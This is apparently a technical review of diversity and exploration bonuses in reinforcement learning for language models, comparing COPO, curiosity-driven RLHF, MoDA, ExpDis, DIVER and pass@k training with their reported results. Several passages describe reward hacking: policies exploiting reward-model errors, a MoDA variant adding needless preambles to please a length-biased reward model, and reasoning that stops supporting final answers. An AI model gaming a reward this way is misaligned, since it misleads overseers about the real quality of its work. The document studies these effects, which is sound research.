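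Clustering by strategy has a smaller advantage over strong baselines. Hu, Wang and colleagues report the area under the pass@k curve, roughly the average pass@k over every $k$ up to some limit. On AIME problems with up to 256 attempts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.302 before reinforcement learning, 0.273 after GRPO and 0.335 with their method. On the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult exam covering many fields, their method only matched the original model, at 0.291, while GRPO fell to 0.273. With Qwen3-8B over 128 attempts, their method scored 0.264 against DAPO's 0.258 on the same exam and 0.381 against 0.375 on physics problems. These gains are small for a method that needs a judge four times the size of the policy. However, they also report that it covers more of the solution strategies that human annotators identified.

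In the DIVER experiments, the most accurate model wasn't the most diverse. Looser clipping alone produced more varied responses than DIVER by both of DIVER's own scores and both embedding measures, but lower accuracy with one attempt and with eight. DIVER uses the same looser clipping, so the two runs differ mainly in the bonus, and adding a reward for diversity made the responses less diverse overall. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that the entropy of the run without the bonus rose late in training, so much of its variety may have been erratic text. DIVER rewards variety only among correct answers, and it may have helped more by directing the policy toward those answers than by making the answers to each prompt more varied.

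## Bonuses where a preference model judges quality

DQO and Darling relied on reward models for open-ended tasks because a product description or a short story has no correct answer to check against. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores become less reliable for text unlike anything in that set. A novelty bonus encourages that kind of text.

The effect of exploration depends on whether anyone collects new comparisons. Suppose people have compared hundreds of formal product descriptions but no humorous ones, and the reward model scores a string of puns far too high. If the reward model stays fixed, a policy that finds this error through exploration learns to write puns. Training the reward model on people's judgments of the new responses can correct the error.

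Some researchers add bonuses in this setting to collect better preference data, so that training can find good responses it would otherwise never test. Others want the finished model to give more varied answers. A method can achieve one goal without the other. For example, a policy that tries a single new style in each round may collect useful comparisons and still end up giving everyone the same answer.

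### Optimism about untested responses

Preference training usually assumes that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $r_1$ exceeds $r_2$ by 1, this probability is about 73%. In online preference learning, the policy generates new responses, a person or another model compares them, the policy learns from the result, and the cycle repeats.

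Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* that this cycle can stall. If a policy always gives the same response to a prompt, it learns nothing about the alternatives. Even if it writes a humorous description once in 1,000 attempts, 100 comparisons of two responses have only an 18% chance of including at least one.

The optimism behind count-based bonuses can correct this. Suppose the estimated reward is 0.6 ± 0.1 for formal descriptions and 0.5 ± 0.4 for humorous ones. A policy that maximises the estimate keeps writing formal descriptions, while one that maximises the upper limit (0.7 for formal, 0.9 for humorous) writes humorous ones. If people like them, the policy has found a better style. If they don't, the upper limit for humour falls and the policy goes back to formal descriptions.

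Three methods applied this idea to language models in 2024: exploratory preference optimization (XPO), self-exploring language models (SELM) and value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). In Bai and colleagues' account, SELM and VPO build the optimism into the estimate of the reward. Their shared idea is to choose the reward function $r$ that maximises

$$\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \alpha \max_{\pi} J_\beta(\pi, r)$$

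Here $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the rejected one, so the first term measures how well $r$ fits the comparisons. $J_\beta(\pi,r)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$. Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, the second term favours one under which some policy could score highly. Raising the reward for humorous descriptions increases the second term without affecting the first, because no comparison includes one. The method also has to fix the overall level of $r$, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Otherwise, adding a constant to every reward would increase the second term and leave the first unchanged. XPO treats each token as a decision and approximates the value of what follows.

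Bai and colleagues object that these methods mostly use the model's own likelihoods to move the policy away from its earlier versions, without measuring how uncertain the reward estimate is. They instead assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features $\phi(x,y)$ and work out which reward functions are plausible given the comparisons. Taking the most favourable plausible reward leads to the objective

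$$\hat J(\pi) = J_\beta(\pi, \hat r) + \xi \sqrt{\bar\phi^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \bar\phi}$$

where $\hat r$ is the best-fitting reward, $\bar\phi$ is the policy's average feature vector and $\xi$ reflects the width of the plausible range. The matrix $\Sigma$ records the feature differences between responses that someone has compared. For a single response, the added term is the square root of an elliptical bonus.

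The guarantee concerns regret, which is how far each round's policy falls short of the best possible one. Bai and colleagues show that, with one new comparison per round, total regret over $T$ rounds will with high probability grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore roughly halves the bound on average regret. One step of the proof looks doubtful. Comparing two nearly identical responses adds almost nothing to $\Sigma$, and the proof doesn't rule out that the uncertainty stays high however many such pairs people compare.

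### Counting prompts and responses together

To make the idea practical, Bai and colleagues replace the uncertainty term with a count. If every prompt–response pair has a feature of its own, the term for one pair becomes $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, where $N$ is how often the pair has occurred. Their method, count-based online preference optimization (COPO), maximises

$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

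$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to training a separate reward model for RLHF. DPO defines the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, so it can train the policy directly on comparisons. The bonus is a separate term alongside this loss and doesn't affect which response wins a comparison. A coin-flipping network like the one in MERCI estimates the counts from a frozen language model's hidden states. The regret guarantee doesn't cover this version, which has neither a linear reward nor exact counts.

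Bai and colleagues trained two models for three rounds on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. In each round, the policy wrote one response to each prompt in a new portion of the data. PairRM, a small ranking model, compared this response with the two already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three became the new training pair. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates in percent after each round. The last three rows come from a test with 20% of the data.

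| Model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Online DPO | 20.5 | 22.1 | 22.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | SELM | 20.5 | 21.8 | 24.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | COPO | 26.4 | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Online DPO | 30.9 | 33.9 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SELM | 31.1 | 33.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | COPO | 33.7 | 34.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama, 20% of data | Online DPO | 26.6 | 28.0 | 28.2 |
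| Llama, 20% of data | SELM | 27.8 | 28.8 | 29.3 |
| Llama, 20% of data | COPO | 28.3 | 30.1 | 31.8 |

COPO has the highest score in every round, which Bai and colleagues attribute to better coverage of the possible responses. But much of its lead appears in the first round, when the starting model writes the responses and the bonus has not yet had any effect. Better coverage therefore can't explain COPO's lead of 5.9 points over DPO on Zephyr after that round. With the full dataset, COPO then improved less between the first and third rounds than either alternative did.

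A difference in training may explain part of COPO's early lead. Bai and colleagues trained COPO with low-rank adaptation, which updates a small set of added parameters, whereas the DPO and SELM results come from training all the parameters. On Llama, even with the bonus at a tenth of its usual weight, COPO scored 32.9% after the first round, two points above DPO. Restoring the usual weight raised the final score from 33.8% to 35.5%, and this 1.7-point gain is a fairer estimate of the bonus's contribution than the early lead.

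The experiment with 20% of the data fits better with the argument that exploration should matter most when the initial comparisons cover little. COPO gained 3.5 points between the first and third rounds, while DPO and SELM each gained about 1.5. However, this result comes from a single model, and the training methods may again have differed.

The accuracy of the ranking also matters. Replacing PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised SELM from 34.7% to 39.2% and COPO from 35.5% to 41.8%. Bai and colleagues argue that a policy that explores more widely needs a ranking model that is accurate over a wider range of text. Neither ranking model learned from the new responses, so the extra data could improve the policy's estimate of the ranking model's rankings but couldn't correct that model's errors about what people prefer.

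A simpler way to explore came fairly close to COPO. Generating five responses and keeping the best for each comparison raised online DPO on Llama from 33.2% to 34.1%, though it took more compute. COPO explores rather cautiously when it collects data. It always picks the most likely next token, like the deterministic policy that Bai and colleagues themselves warn about, so the bonus can produce new data only by changing the single response to each prompt from one round to the next.

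The results also depend on the correction for length. Without it, SELM scored higher than COPO on Llama, 34.8% to 32.9%. On Zephyr, COPO's responses grew longer in the last round while its corrected score slipped, and Bai and colleagues suspect that longer responses earned the bonus because they looked new. They don't measure how much the trained model's answers to the same prompt vary, so COPO's results are evidence about the quality of preference training, not about variety.

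### Curiosity at each token

In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) explicitly aim for variety. They add a prediction-error bonus to ordinary RLHF, where a fixed reward model scores each complete response. The bonus applies to individual tokens, so it can reward a choice in the middle of a response.

In earlier work on games, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. The agents performed surprisingly well without any game score, but the method had limitations where events were random. Text generation avoids part of this problem because adding a given token always produces the same text.

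Let $s_t$ be the reference model's hidden state for the text so far and $a_t$ the next token. A small network $f$ predicts the encoded state that follows, and the bonus is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the most likely token} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(\phi(s_t), \psi(a_t)) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\phi$ encodes the state and $\psi(a_t)$ is the token's embedding. If the policy writes "The" and then its most likely next word, it earns nothing for that word. If it picks a less likely word, it earns more when the resulting text is hard to predict. About 20% of sampled tokens qualify. Sun and colleagues rescale the bonuses by their mean and spread, so the bonus for the least familiar tokens needn't fade as the network learns.

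The experiments used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, trained on summaries of online posts and on general instructions. With Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary RLHF reduced the share of distinct word sequences across ten summaries of the same post from 0.35 to 0.23. The bonus raised it to 0.29, recovering about half of the loss. RLHF also raised similarity in meaning, measured by embeddings, from 0.56 to 0.67. The bonus lowered it only to 0.66, recovering about a tenth of the lost variety. Across the four models, the bonus recovered 8% to 51% of the variety lost in wording but only 6% to 18% of that lost in meaning.

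The contrast is sharper on general instructions. Three of the four models produced more distinct word sequences after training with the bonus than before RLHF, but all four models' answers remained more alike in meaning than before RLHF. A bonus for unusual tokens evidently changes phrasing more than content.

It did so with little loss of quality. Reward-model scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.16. The same reward model had guided training, but ratings from a separate judge, GPT-4, rose for every model by 0.1 to 0.5 points out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. GPT-4 also compared sets of summaries for 50 posts and chose the curiosity-trained model's set as more varied for 46% to 58% of them, depending on the model.

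The rule about the most likely token seems to matter for quality. When Sun and colleagues awarded the bonus on every token with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the summaries were about as varied as before, but their average reward-model score fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

### One model with several modes

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), which trains one model to answer differently under each numbered role assigned in the prompt. An instruction such as "You are role 3" comes before the user's request, and six roles produce the six responses in each GRPO group. The roles have no descriptions, so any differences between them have to emerge in training. After training, users can ask under several roles to get several ideas, or leave the role out to get one answer.

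The reward for response $y_i$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_i = r_{\text{quality}} + 100 \cdot \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau_x] \cdot \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - e_i^\top e_j}{2} + \text{penalties}$$

Here $s_i$ is the reward model's score, $\tau_x$ is a threshold for that prompt, and $e_i$ is the response's embedding. The distance is to the nearest alternative, so a response with an exact duplicate gets no reward for diversity. The average distance, by contrast, could be large even if six responses formed three pairs of duplicates. The penalties apply to excessive length, switching to another language, and formatting faults such as repeating the role's label.

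Each prompt has its own threshold, because a fixed one would be too strict for hard prompts and too lenient for easy ones. Before training, the frozen starting model answers each prompt five times. The threshold is the lowest of the five scores plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the mean and the highest score. If the scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 4), or 3. A response that scores between 3 and 4 can then earn the diversity bonus, even though that is below the starting model's average.

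The quality reward is positive above the threshold and negative below it, and it levels off at both ends. Once a response passes the threshold, distance, with its weight of 100, is therefore likely to affect the total reward more than quality does. A gain of 0.05 in distance adds 5 points, while further gains in quality add less and less.

The title refers to a test in which models named a shade of blue 100 times. MoDA, trained from Qwen3-8B, named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original model. The table compares the two models on three open-ended benchmarks. Distance is the average embedding distance between answers to one prompt, and quality is each benchmark's own score. In the last three rows, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

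| Benchmark | Distance, original | Distance, MoDA | Quality, original | Quality, MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.22 | 0.47 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| HypoBench | 0.14 | 0.55 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| PreScience | 0.16 | 0.18 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
| NoveltyBench, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.80 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| HypoBench, with reasoning | 0.16 | 0.88 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| PreScience, with reasoning | 0.14 | 0.19 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

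On HypoBench, where models propose hypotheses to explain data, variety rose a lot and quality fell slightly. On PreScience, where they propose a follow-up to earlier research, MoDA gained little variety. DivPO without reasoning, which trains on preference pairs favouring rare, high-quality answers, reached a distance of 0.23 there at the same quality. PreScience scores a proposal by its resemblance to the paper that scientists wrote, so a good idea can score low because it differs from that paper.

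The NoveltyBench result with reasoning is more worrying. The quality score, which adds up the ratings of a model's answers to a prompt, fell by almost a third as the distance tripled. On a fourth set of open-ended prompts, Infinite-Chat, the distance with reasoning reached 0.91, so the answers to a single prompt had almost nothing in common. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that MoDA beats every alternative on both quality and variety on Infinite-Chat, but it measures quality by accuracy on seven general tests, taken without any role, rather than by rating the varied answers.

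When the model answered without reasoning first, MoDA raised its accuracy on those seven tests from 62.9% to 73.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from three multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 22.2% to 57.9%. With reasoning, the original model already scored 75.8%, and the MoDA model scored 76.8%. MoDA may have taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions properly without reasoning first, which would be useful but has little to do with variety.

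The published examples show both the benefit and the risk. The original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The six roles named six different books, four of them with "Night" or "Midnight" in the title. When asked for a reply to a chess opening by White, one role gave another move for White instead of a move for Black.

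An ablation removes the threshold. The table shows average accuracy on the seven general tests, with and without a role in the prompt, and the distance between answers on Infinite-Chat. All models answered without reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy, no role | Accuracy, with roles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (roles only in the prompt) | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.15 |
| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.13 |
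| Diversity reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.99 |
| Weighted sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| Weighted sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.98 |
| Weighted sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.97 |
| MoDA (threshold, diversity weight 100) | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.26 |

At the same diversity weight, accuracy with roles was 71.6% with the threshold and 5.4% without it. This is strong evidence that the threshold prevents a collapse at that weight, although the version without it, a weighted sum, may also have lacked the penalties. With a weight of 1, the weighted sum came much closer to MoDA on both accuracy and variety, so the threshold may mainly help by removing the need to tune the weight carefully. The size of MoDA's gain in variety is less certain, because its distance is 0.26 in this table but 0.48 in the main results for the same prompts, and *Forty Shades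 of Blue* doesn't explain the difference.

The threshold is also only as reliable as its reward model, which tended to favour long answers. A version of MoDA trained from another model, GLM-4-9B, learned to begin its answers with needless preambles, and its NoveltyBench quality fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Deleting the preambles raised the score to 3.3. This version also switched languages so often that it needed a much heavier language penalty.

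The bonus was attached to a role instruction that users can leave out, so even the failed runs in the ablation did little harm to answers given without a role. The model trained only for diversity scored 10.7% with roles but 61.1% without them, close to the original 62.9%.

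## The case for keeping the bonus out of the final model's reward

Almost all the bonuses above go directly into the reward of the model that people will use. Punjwani and Goldblum argue that novelty pressure should act on a separate model that nobody deploys. Other researchers drop the novelty score and reward a set of rollouts for containing at least one correct answer.

### What the verifier doesn't check

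A model uses the same parameters for mathematics as for answering history questions, following formatting instructions and solving logic puzzles. An update that makes an unusual algebra solution more likely can therefore also change what the model writes about history. If no training prompt asks about history, the reward does not reflect any resulting errors and provides no signal for later updates to correct them. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high reward.

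Ordinary RLVR has the same blind spot, but they claim that a novelty bonus makes it more dangerous by pushing the policy away from familiar behaviour. Giving the bonus only for correct answers doesn't remove this risk, because the damage can appear on prompts that training never uses. A KL penalty might limit the damage, but their runs omit it, as do the DIVER runs that led to the opposite conclusion about general ability.

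### An explorer and a student

Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis) trains two copies of the same model. The explorer trains with DAPO and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus an RND bonus on correct answers. The bonus is the average error of three small predictor networks, whose inputs are the model's activations a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through its layers, averaged over the response's tokens.

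The student never receives the bonus. A filter discards explorer solutions that are wrong, run past the length limit or fall into repetitive loops, then keeps the shortest remaining solution to each problem, up to 500 in total. The student makes two passes over these solutions, learning to imitate them, and then trains with DAPO with correctness as the only reward.

The full version repeats this for several rounds, with several explorers in each. Each round's student becomes the starting point for the next round's explorers and student. Over four rounds the bonus weight falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and each round uses new problems.

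The filter reduces the variety that reaches the student. If an explorer solves a problem both by factoring and by graphing, the filter passes on only the shorter solution. Any variety the student learns must come from different approaches to different problems, or from problems it couldn't previously solve.

### Accuracy with and without separation

Punjwani and Goldblum tested Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3, three small models that already had substantial post-training. Each method had 300 reinforcement learning updates, and each update used four problems with 16 rollouts per problem. ExpDis used 200 updates for explorers and 100 for students, plus a short imitation stage not counted in the 300. The table gives pass@1 and pass@64 in percent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

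| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.42 / 73.82 | 61.06 / 79.86 | 27.95 / 56.50 |
| DAPO | 45.63 / 74.64 | 62.58 / 81.14 | 29.63 / 60.12 |
| DAPO with the bonus | 45.08 / 74.43 | 62.20 / 80.82 | 29.21 / 59.22 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.93 / 77.83 | 64.69 / 84.50 | 32.16 / 64.59 |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.81 / 83.04 | 66.50 / 87.63 | 34.76 / 72.56 |

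According to these figures, adding the bonus directly to DAPO lowered pass@1 by about half a point and also slightly lowered pass@64, which a novelty bonus is supposed to raise. The student improved on both measures. In a separate evaluation of general knowledge, logic and instruction following, DAPO with the bonus scored below the starting model. Punjwani and Goldblum call these drops modest but expect larger ones in longer runs, which they didn't test.

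Strangely, however, the figures for DAPO with the bonus equal three-quarters of DAPO's score plus a quarter of the starting model's, to within 0.01 points, for all three models and all seven reported values of $k$. For example, 0.75 × 45.63 + 0.25 × 43.42 is 45.08.

The same table includes a DAPO run with four times as many updates, which one round of ExpDis appears to beat. The longer run's scores are halfway between those of DAPO and one-round ExpDis in all 21 cases, again to within 0.01. Separate training runs would almost never produce such a regular pattern. The two sets of figures may be placeholders or interpolated values left in the table by mistake. Until someone explains the pattern or repeats the runs with the released code, these figures are poor evidence about either method.

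Punjwani and Goldblum also tried direct bonuses with weights from 0.25 to 2, using three random seeds, and report that mean accuracy in mathematics was lower than with DAPO. This supports their view better than their other comparisons do, because they don't report repeated runs for those, and three of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

Even at face value, the results come from a setting with little loss of diversity for a bonus to correct. Plain DAPO raised pass@64 for all three models, and the token entropy of Qwen3-1.7B rose slightly, from 0.237 to 0.251. The loss may take more than 300 small updates to appear.

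### What produces the student's gain

The student's gain could come from the explorer's novelty or from the rest of the procedure. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.05% with DAPO and 52.76% with one round of ExpDis. ExpDis scored 49.79% without the filter and 49.84% without the student's final reinforcement learning. Both stages therefore seem necessary, although the gain over DAPO is less than one extra problem out of 30.

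The reported tables lack the most useful control, the same procedure with a bonus weight of zero. This control matters because imitating filtered solutions and then training again can help without a novelty bonus. Punjwani and Goldblum note that DeepSeek-R1's developers used a similar sequence.

Changing the novelty score made only a modest difference. One round of ExpDis averaged 48.93% over the five benchmarks with RND, 48.06% with a version of the elliptical bonus, and 47.37% with the distance to the most similar earlier solutions. DAPO averaged 45.63%. Either all three scores help the model find useful solutions, or much of the gain comes from imitation and retraining.

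During reinforcement learning, the student also had one-fifth the learning rate of the explorer and the DAPO runs. Smaller and fewer updates could protect its general abilities even if the explorer's bonus did no harm. This is conjecture, but a comparison at equal learning rates would test it.

### How much variety reaches the student

Giving the bonus only to a separate explorer model lets researchers use bonus weights that might ruin a deployed model. The table shows how many different final answers Qwen3-1.7B explorers and their students gave per AIME 2024 problem. For comparison, the starting model gave 8.94, the model trained with DAPO gave 8.50, and the model trained with DAPO and a direct bonus gave 9.39.

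| Bonus weight | Explorer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.60 | 9.63 |
| 0.5 | 12.61 | 9.93 |
| 0.75 | 14.44 | 10.02 |
| 1.0 | 16.28 | 9.30 |
| 2.0 | 23.61 | 7.87 |

An AIME problem has one correct answer, so at least 22 of the 23.61 answers at the highest weight were wrong. The explorer received its bonus only for correct answers in training, but on test problems the added variety was mostly in its wrong answers. At that weight, the student's answers were less varied than the starting model's. Punjwani and Goldblum found that a weight of about 0.5 gave the most accurate student, so separating the explorer from the student makes a stronger novelty bonus useful, but only up to a point.

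The number of different solution strategies is a better sign of useful variety. Punjwani and Goldblum sorted each model's answers into clusters by strategy, using a classifier trained by Li and colleagues, and divided the number of clusters by the number of answers. This ratio was 0.100 for the starting model, 0.096 after DAPO and 0.143 after several rounds of ExpDis. With 64 answers per problem, that would be about six strategies for the starting model and nine for the ExpDis student.

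Over successive rounds, the student came to use almost as many strategies as its explorers, while its wording became less varied. Punjwani and Goldblum conclude that varied wording is a poor target for exploration.

Faithfulness, meaning whether a response's reasoning supports its final answer, usually fell when explorers trained with the bonus. The decline was mild by the last round, and the students largely avoided it. It matters because a verifier that checks only final answers can't detect reasoning that doesn't support them.

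### A conflicting result outside mathematics

DIVER adds a diversity bonus directly to the final model's reward. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that it beat GRPO with looser clipping by 3.6 points on tasks outside mathematics. Both models scored far above the 27.3% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged on those tasks before training. This seems to contradict the claim that a direct bonus damages general ability, but the experiment behind that claim differed from this one in many ways.

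| | Direct RND bonus | DIVER |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Already trained for instructions or reasoning | A mathematics base model in the main test |
| What earns the bonus | Unfamiliar internal activations | Wording or formulas that differ within the group |
| Bonus weight | 0.5 throughout | 0.1, then decreasing |
| Limit on the bonus | None | 0.065 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
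| Rollouts used for updates | 19,200 | 358,400 |
| Main comparison for general ability | The starting model | GRPO without the bonus |

The last row partly resolves the contradiction. A bonus can produce a better model than GRPO alone even when reinforcement learning as a whole leaves some ability lower than in the starting model. Such a drop doesn't by itself show how much of the harm came from the bonus and how much from the surrounding DAPO training.

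The starting models also differed in how far their performance could fall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 12.2% on GPQA, where random guessing among the four options would score 25%. It was evidently failing to give usable answers, and much of its later improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format. Punjwani and Goldblum started from models that already followed instructions well, so the same kind of training could more easily make them worse.

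DIVER's gains on two other models that had already received further training are inconclusive. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average outside mathematics rose from 51.6% to 53.5%, but nearly all of that gain came from GPQA, where the score rose from 14.8% to 20.4%. With a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, most of the gain also came from GPQA, where the score rose from 2.6% to 10.7%. All four GPQA scores are below chance. The better evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test that both studies used, where DIVER beat GRPO with four of five models by 1.2 to 3.8 points.

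The size of the bonus and when it applies could also matter. DIVER's small bonus has the most effect in groups where every answer is correct, which DAPO normally skips. If the RND runs skipped those groups based on correctness, their bonus acted only in groups with mistakes, where it competed with the correctness signal. The RND runs also used a higher learning rate and only four problems per update, which probably made the updates noisier. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, and neither study varies them one at a time.

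Hu, Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem that would make it unnecessary to keep the bonus out of the final model's reward, but their bonus does not meet a condition of the older result on which the theorem relies. They define the bonus for each token as the change it makes in the response's diversity score. This form of reward shaping can leave the best policy unchanged, but the older result requires the score to end at the same value for every response. In their method, the changes add up to the diversity score of the whole response, which varies. With a weight of 0.1, two correct answers with scores of 0.2 and 0.6 earn total rewards of 1.02 and 1.06, so a policy that maximises reward would produce only the second. DIVER's small, gated bonus does ensure that a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one, but only on problems that the verifier checks.

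The studies also disagree about the quality of reasoning. Hu, Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to rank solutions for completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, and it put DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases. The five models' first-place shares add up to 168%, so many first places were ties. Such a ranking can favor clear presentation, while faithfulness concerns one specific fault, so both results could be right.

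### Rewarding a set for containing a success

Pass@k training doesn't need a second model or a definition of novelty. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a set of $k$ rollouts a reward of 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise. They average each rollout's advantage over all the sets it could belong to, so the result doesn't depend on one particular grouping.

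Suppose one of four rollouts is correct and $k$ is 2. Three of the six pairs contain the correct rollout, so the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A successful pair has an advantage of 1 and a failed pair has −1. The correct rollout appears only in successful pairs, so its advantage is 1. Each wrong rollout appears in one successful pair and two failed ones, so its advantage averages to −0.33. The table compares these values with GRPO's.

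| Correct rollouts out of four | GRPO: correct, wrong | Pass@2 training: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73, −0.58 | 1.00, −0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00, −1.00 | 0.45, −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.58, −1.73 | 0, 0 |

When three rollouts are correct, every pair contains a success, so training makes no update on that problem. GRPO would keep updating on it and concentrating the policy further, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues called overtraining.

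Nothing in this calculation compares methods or wording. The effect comes from diminishing returns, since a second success adds nothing to a set that already has one. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k=8$, the pass@k update is the ordinary update multiplied by 6.9 for a problem the policy solves 2% of the time and by 0.06 for one it solves half the time. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to show that, for any single prompt, the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in size.

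In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) calculate how the reweighting would change success rates if training with a KL penalty reached its optimum. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the ordinary objective raises a 1% success rate to about 7% and a 90% rate to 98.5%. The pass@4 objective raises the 1% rate to about 24% and leaves the 90% rate almost unchanged. They also show that ordinary training can reach the pass@4 optimum if each problem's reward is multiplied by a suitable factor, which they estimate from the starting model's success rate. Their version matched a method that trains on sets of rollouts, and it generated far fewer rollouts.

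At that optimum, correct answers to the same problem keep their original proportions. If the starting model solves a problem by factoring 15 times as often as by graphing, the trained model does too. Pass@k training can therefore stop a rare solution from disappearing on problems the policy already solves, but it doesn't favour that solution over a common one, which the unlikeliness reward does.

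A pass@k reward can favour variety without a diversity bonus when the policy can't tell which method a problem needs. Suppose 60% of a set of similar-looking problems require one method and 40% require another. Always using the first method gives a pass@1 and a pass@2 of 60%. Using the first method in 60% of attempts and the second in the rest raises pass@2 to 76%, the best possible, but lowers pass@1 to 52%.

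### Several attempts against one

Barakat and colleagues identify another reason pass@k training can reduce single-attempt accuracy: all prompts share the same parameters. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 2% to 3% but lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 88%. With $k=8$, the easy problem's pass@8 barely changes, so the update raises average pass@8 even though it lowers average pass@1. This resembles the hidden damage that Punjwani and Goldblum describe, except that the affected problems are in the training set and an evaluator can measure the loss.

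Chen, Qin and colleagues found that the two measures can also improve together. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles. Ordinary training raised pass@1 from 4.7% to 12.9%, pass@k training raised it to 17.9%, and pass@k training followed by ordinary training raised it to 30.8%. This sequence puts exploration and optimisation in separate training stages, much as ExpDis puts them in separate models.

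The effect was much smaller with a 32-billion-parameter model, which reached 45.2% with ordinary training and 46.8% with the two-stage sequence. A large part of the smaller model's gain came from cryptography puzzles, where it scored 1.2% after ordinary training and 96.9% after both stages. The larger model scored 95.8% on these puzzles after ordinary training. Pass@k training may have helped the smaller model overcome a difficulty that the larger one didn't have.

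Chen, Qin and colleagues tested whether the benefit came just from rewarding some wrong answers, which the method does when a wrong answer shares a set with a correct one. Rewarding a random 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers as if they were correct made results worse, so the structure of the sets matters.

The evidence on whether pass@k training keeps responses varied is mixed. In puzzle experiments, it produced more varied wrong answers than ordinary training and kept entropy higher. But in mathematics runs by Hu, Zhang and colleagues, it produced the least varied responses of the four methods compared. Pass@k training avoids putting further pressure on problems the model already solves, but that evidently doesn't guarantee varied text.

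The idea extends to partial scores through max@k, the expected best score among $k$ rollouts. Takashiro and colleagues calculate a response's advantage as the average best score of sets that contain it minus that of sets that don't. Suppose four programs pass 90%, 60%, 60% and 10% of their tests, and $k$ is 2. The best score is 0.9 in every pair that contains the top program and 0.6 in every other pair, so the top program's advantage is 0.3. Each of the other programs has an advantage of −0.1. Subtracting the mean score of 0.55 would give the two 60% programs an advantage of 0.05, so max@k puts more emphasis on producing one excellent attempt.

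The calculation also makes the advantages in each group add up to zero, which reduces random variation in the updates. An earlier estimator, PKPO, lacks this property and never gives a response a negative advantage. Takashiro and colleagues report that, on five mathematics benchmarks, their method improved average pass@256 by 5.2% over PKPO with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4% with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few attempts.

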